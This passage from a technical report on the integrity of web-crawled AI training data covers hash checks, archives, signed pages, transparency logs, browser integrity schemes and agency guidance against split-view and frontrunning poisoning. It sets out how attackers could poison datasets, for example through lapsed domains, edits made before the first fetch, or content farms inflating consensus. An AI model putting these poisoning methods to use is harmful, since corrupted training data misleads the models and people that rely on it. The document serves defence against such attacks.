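Reusing copies from existing crawls would save fetches, but those copies would cover only a small share of the pages. Only about 14% of the pages that Common Crawl fetched successfully in July 2022 were also in *ClueWeb22*, whose ten billion pages date from around February of that year. Many of the copies would also differ without any tampering, because the two crawls were about five months apart.

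The scrapers also have to be independent. Three scrapers that use the same cloud provider and send the same name are effectively one, because a server that recognises one will recognise the others.

Even independent observers can all record the same false page. If the hospital's domain lapses and a new owner shows "50 mg" to every visitor, all three will store "50 mg" and the rule will accept it. Only a copy fetched before the new owner took over would differ.

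## Who can vouch for the copy that a page is compared with?

If the hospital's domain lapses and a new owner posts a false dose, a copy from before the lapse exposes the error only if that copy was correct. Suppose an intruder had already changed "5 mg" to "50 mg" when the dataset's maintainer first fetched the page. The maintainer then publishes a hash of the false version, and every later fetch that still reads "50 mg" passes the check, because a matching hash proves only that the page has not changed since the reference copy was made.

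This first-copy problem is worst for general crawls. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted "golden" snapshot to check later fetches against, and no curator who could detect malicious edits. Honest owners may also change a page by almost any amount between versions, so a page can't be trusted just because it changed only a little.

Four parties could provide evidence of what the hospital's site served on a given date, but none of them can establish that the dose was correct, because that requires someone who knows the medicine.

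| Who vouches | What the evidence shows | Whom the checker has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's maintainer | The page matches what the maintainer fetched | The maintainer and anyone who can alter the index | The page was already false, or an insider changed the index |
| An independent archive | The archive received this page on this date | The archive's staff and software | The archive captured a false page, or never captured the page at all |
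| The site itself | The page came from somebody who can use the site's key | The owner and anyone with access to the publishing software | A dishonest owner or an intruder signs a false page |
| A public log | Everyone received the same entry, which existed by a certain date | The independent parties who countersign the log | The entry records a false page |

### The maintainer and the archive

Carlini and colleagues' hash check works only if maintainers are honest, they give every user the same index, nobody has poisoned that index, and the download program actually compares the hashes. Users already trust maintainers and programs in these ways, so the check was quick to introduce. But if an intruder replaces both an address's caption and its hash in the index, the check will accept whatever the intruder wants.

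An archive can help by supplying an older copy. If the maintainer first fetched the hospital page in 2026 and found "50 mg", but an archive captured "5 mg" in 2023, the checker knows that the dose changed before the dataset existed. The change may still be a genuine revision. An attacker could have made the two copies agree only by altering the page before the 2023 capture or by breaking into the archive as well.

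An archive's copy is weaker evidence if outsiders can choose when it is made. Some archives save any page on request, so an attacker who controls the hospital page for an hour could have the false version saved under that day's date. Several captures from routine crawls, spread over years, are stronger evidence. An archive can also alter its copies afterwards, as the experiment with the NASA page showed.

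Signatures can show who made an archived copy. *WACZ Signing and Verification*, a working draft by Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, proposes a way to sign WACZ files, which are packages of archived web pages. A recipient could then check who created a package, even after others had passed it on. However, the creator could have edited the page before signing, so the recipient still has to rely on the creator's reputation.

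### Signed pages

The hospital could vouch for its own page by sending a hash with it. Polli and Pardue's *RFC 9530*, a proposed internet standard from 2024, defines two headers (lines of information sent with a page) for this purpose. Content-Digest holds a hash of the content in one response, and Repr-Digest holds a hash of the whole page, even if the response contains only part of it.

Both hashes, like the digests in crawl archives, depend on whether the server compressed the page. A crawler that cuts off long responses, as Common Crawl does, can't check either hash for the pages it cuts short.

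A digest on its own is useful against accidents but not against someone who intercepts the connection, because that person can replace the page and the digest together. A signature prevents this. IETF's *RFC 9421*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes how to sign parts of a web message. It has no way to sign the content directly and relies on the digest instead:

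1. The hospital's server hashes the page and puts the digest in a header.
2. The server signs that header with a private key.
3. The crawler checks the signature with the hospital's public key.
4. The crawler hashes the page it received and compares the result with the digest.

If somebody alters the dose in transit, step 4 fails, and if they replace the digest too, step 3 fails. They could also remove the signature, so the crawler needs to know in advance that the hospital signs its pages.

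An encrypted connection prevents most alteration in transit, but it protects the page only during that connection. A crawler can store a signature with the page, so that someone who trains on the snapshot years later can check it again. The signature should also cover the page's address and the date, or an attacker could present an old signed page as a new one.

A dishonest owner can sign a false page. If the hospital's publishing software signs every page automatically, an intruder who changes the dose through that software also gets a valid signature, without stealing the key. The hospital could keep the key on a separate computer and have an editor approve each version, but this would be impractical for a page with a comment area or a clock in its menu.

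When a domain changes hands, the new owner normally doesn't have the old key. They can publish a new key or stop signing, and a checker that remembers the old key will notice either. But an honest hospital that loses its key has to do the same, so a checker that rejected every new key would lock it out permanently. HPKP, an abandoned web standard that let sites tell browsers which keys to accept, carried this risk. If the buyer also takes over the hospital's servers and keys, the signatures continue as before.

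### A public log of dataset entries

A signature also doesn't show whether the maintainer gave every user the same list. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log for this, modelled on Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to identify websites, and Certificate Transparency records the certificates in public logs so that a domain's owner can find any that someone wrongly obtained for it. A dataset's log would record each address with its caption and the hash of its content.

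The maintainer builds a hash tree with one leaf per entry, much like the trees described earlier for the parts of a page:

leaf = H(address, caption, hash of content)

Suppose two universities download the index. Each builds the tree from its own copy and gets a 32-byte root. If the roots match, the two copies are identical, including the captions. If a compromised maintainer had given one university a different hash for the hospital page, the roots would differ.

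A user can check one entry without downloading the whole list, as with a single paragraph of a page. The user needs only an inclusion proof, which is the set of other hashes that connect the entry to the root. For an index of five billion entries, the proof contains at most 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

The list may also grow between two downloads, which changes the root. A consistency proof shows that the longer list begins with all the entries of the shorter one, unaltered and in the same order. Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, explains the idea with a simpler structure, the hash chain. For entries e₁, e₂ and so on:

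c₁ = H(e₁)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Someone who knows c₁ and receives e₂ and e₃ can compute c₃ and compare it with the published value. If the log's operator has changed e₁, the values won't match. With a hash tree, the operator can prove that e₁ is unchanged without sending every new entry.

An operator could still rewrite the entire log and show the new version only to people who never saw the old one. Rosenberg's design prevents this with witnesses, independent parties who store the log's last value. A witness signs and timestamps a new value only after checking that the new log extends the old one. Users accept a value if witnesses they trust have signed it.

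If a witness countersigned the log entry for the hospital page, with the time, in 2024, nobody can create a different reference copy in 2026 and claim that it is two years old. But the log can't show that the page was sound in 2024. If the page already contained the false figure "50 mg" when it was first fetched, the log will preserve the hash of that version and show that everyone received the same false figure.

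Carlini and colleagues proposed the dataset log as future work and did not build one. The IETF's draft *SCITT Architecture* (2025) describes a more general design, in which services record signed statements in verifiable logs. A maintainer could use such a service to record the root of each release.

### Integrity checks in web browsers

Browser developers are working on a similar log for websites, called Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT). They want to protect services such as encrypted messaging, where a compromised server could send a few users altered program code that leaks their messages. According to Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026), the project's partners include Cloudflare, Meta and the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

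A site that joins WAICT publishes a manifest of its files' hashes and adds the manifest's own hash to the site's log. A separate organisation keeps a tree with one entry per participating domain, and witnesses check and sign each new version. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the signatures, confirms that the manifest is in the log and compares the files with their hashes.

Attackers who take over a site might try to withdraw it from the scheme, serve altered code and then join again. In Rosenberg's design, browsers come with a list of participating sites, so a site can't leave unnoticed. The tree also keeps a dated marker in place of a withdrawn entry for some time. Rosenberg suggests that browsers could wait, for example 24 hours, before accepting a withdrawal.

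The design lets a site leave even if its owner has lost every key, because domains get sold or seized. The buyer of the hospital's domain could therefore withdraw and start again, but the tree would record a new creation date. A training scraper could treat that date as a sign that ownership may have changed. The date would be less ambiguous than a new key alone, though an honest owner might also withdraw and rejoin.

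WAICT would do less to protect a page's text than its scripts. A manifest can list the hash of an HTML page as well as the hashes of scripts, as Rosenberg's example does. But if the menu shows the current time, the hospital would need a new manifest for every request. And no check of this kind stops the owner from logging a false page. The log's goal is "Detection, not prevention!" according to *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, the slides for a conference talk by Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues (2026).

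As of July 2026, WAICT was still a proposal. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) lists a prototype in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version, along with a demonstration site and a draft specification.

Most browsers already support a simpler check. A page can state the expected hash of a script it loads from elsewhere, and the browser refuses to run the script if its hash differs. A newer header, Integrity-Policy, lets a site block scripts without a stated hash. Kilic (2025), in *Intent to prototype and ship*, calls the header a first milestone towards integrity for whole web applications and notes that Chrome already had it in July 2025. Firefox has supported it since version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

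Code Verify, a browser extension that Meta released in 2022, checks the code of WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Meta publishes a list of hashes of the code and sends Cloudflare the list's root, a single hash computed from the whole list. The extension checks the downloaded files against the list, and the list's root against Cloudflare's copy. An attacker would need to compromise either both companies or the extension to serve altered code unnoticed. A dataset's maintainer could likewise deposit the root of each index with another organisation, which would be much easier than running a full log.

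Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT* (2025) checks code on any participating site, but its Firefox version is experimental and had only 32 users when its download page was archived.

All of these checks run in a reader's browser, and the ones in use cover code. If an intruder changes the dose in the hospital's HTML, none of them will warn a training scraper.

### Storing the pages instead of their hashes

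According to Carlini and colleagues, the simplest defence against split-view poisoning would be to publish the content instead of a list of addresses. Everyone would then train on the same files, so later changes to the original sites would not affect the training data. Harmless edits would cause no false alarms, and pages that had gone offline would still be available.

Cost is one obstacle to a maintainer storing and distributing copies. The images in LAION-5B take up well over a thousand times as much space as their SHA-256 hashes, and the maintainer would also have to pay to send them to users. Cost is less of an obstacle for text, which takes up far less space than images, and Common Crawl already stores and distributes billions of pages.

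The copyright problem is harder to solve with money. The maintainers of YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million photos and videos, could distribute the content because its creators had released it under Creative Commons licences, but most web pages have no such licence.

Privacy is another obstacle to storing copies. If a hospital removes a patient's name from a page, anyone who fetches the page later will get the corrected version, but a stored copy keeps the name. Storing copies also makes a dataset's maintainers responsible for the content. LAION-5B included links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and if its maintainers had published the images as well as the links, they would have been distributing that material themselves.

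Storing a page's content, like storing only its hash, doesn't show whether the first copy was accurate. If the page listed a false dose when it was first saved, the stored copy will too. But investigators can read a stored copy, whereas a hash only lets them detect that a later page is different.

A maintainer can combine the two approaches by publishing the hashes and keeping a private copy of the content. When a user reports a mismatch, the maintainer can compare the versions and judge whether the change matters. This avoids the cost of distributing the content, though keeping private copies may still raise legal questions.

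In WAICT, too, the logs hold only hashes, and a separate "asset host" stores the files. The host can refuse to supply a file but can't substitute a false one, because the recipient checks the file against the logged hash. In a dataset built this way, the host could delete a page for legal reasons without breaking the log. Users would still see that an entry had existed but could no longer check what it contained.

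### What government agencies advise

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published the guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) jointly with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

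To counter split-view poisoning, the agencies advise maintainers to publish hashes and users to check them. They also recommend that maintainers periodically fetch the items again and remove or flag those that have changed. This would require a lot of reviewing for Conceptual Captions, where 1.8 million images no longer matched after five years.

The agencies advise users to guard against frontrunning poisoning by accepting only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. They advise organisations that make snapshots to capture pages in random order, or to freeze edits until moderators have reviewed them. They warn that both measures depend on curators who can recognise malicious edits.

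These recommendations largely follow Carlini and colleagues, and the guidance repeats their figures, so the agencies are endorsing that work rather than adding independent evidence for it. The guidance is also out of date in describing Wikipedia's snapshots as twice-monthly, since Wikimedia decided to make them monthly in January 2026. It is unclear whether the agencies have revised the document since version 1.0.

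The agencies also recommend a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. Before each training run, developers should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails. These measures protect data only after a developer has collected it. If the hospital page was false when the crawler arrived, the developer will sign and protect the false version.

For that earlier stage, the agencies want maintainers to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate when they publish it. Nobody can read billions of pages, so such a certificate would mainly show who takes responsibility for the dataset and how they filtered it.

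The advice on general web crawls is more cautious, because they have no curated original to hash. The agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many sites instead of one. But the number of sites is easy to inflate, as the Slovak content farm with its 2,851 sites shows. The rule would also discard correct information that only one specialist hospital publishes.

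The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data properly not to use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. Anyone following that advice strictly would have to avoid Common Crawl for now, because neither WAICT nor the browser checks already in use can verify the pages in it.
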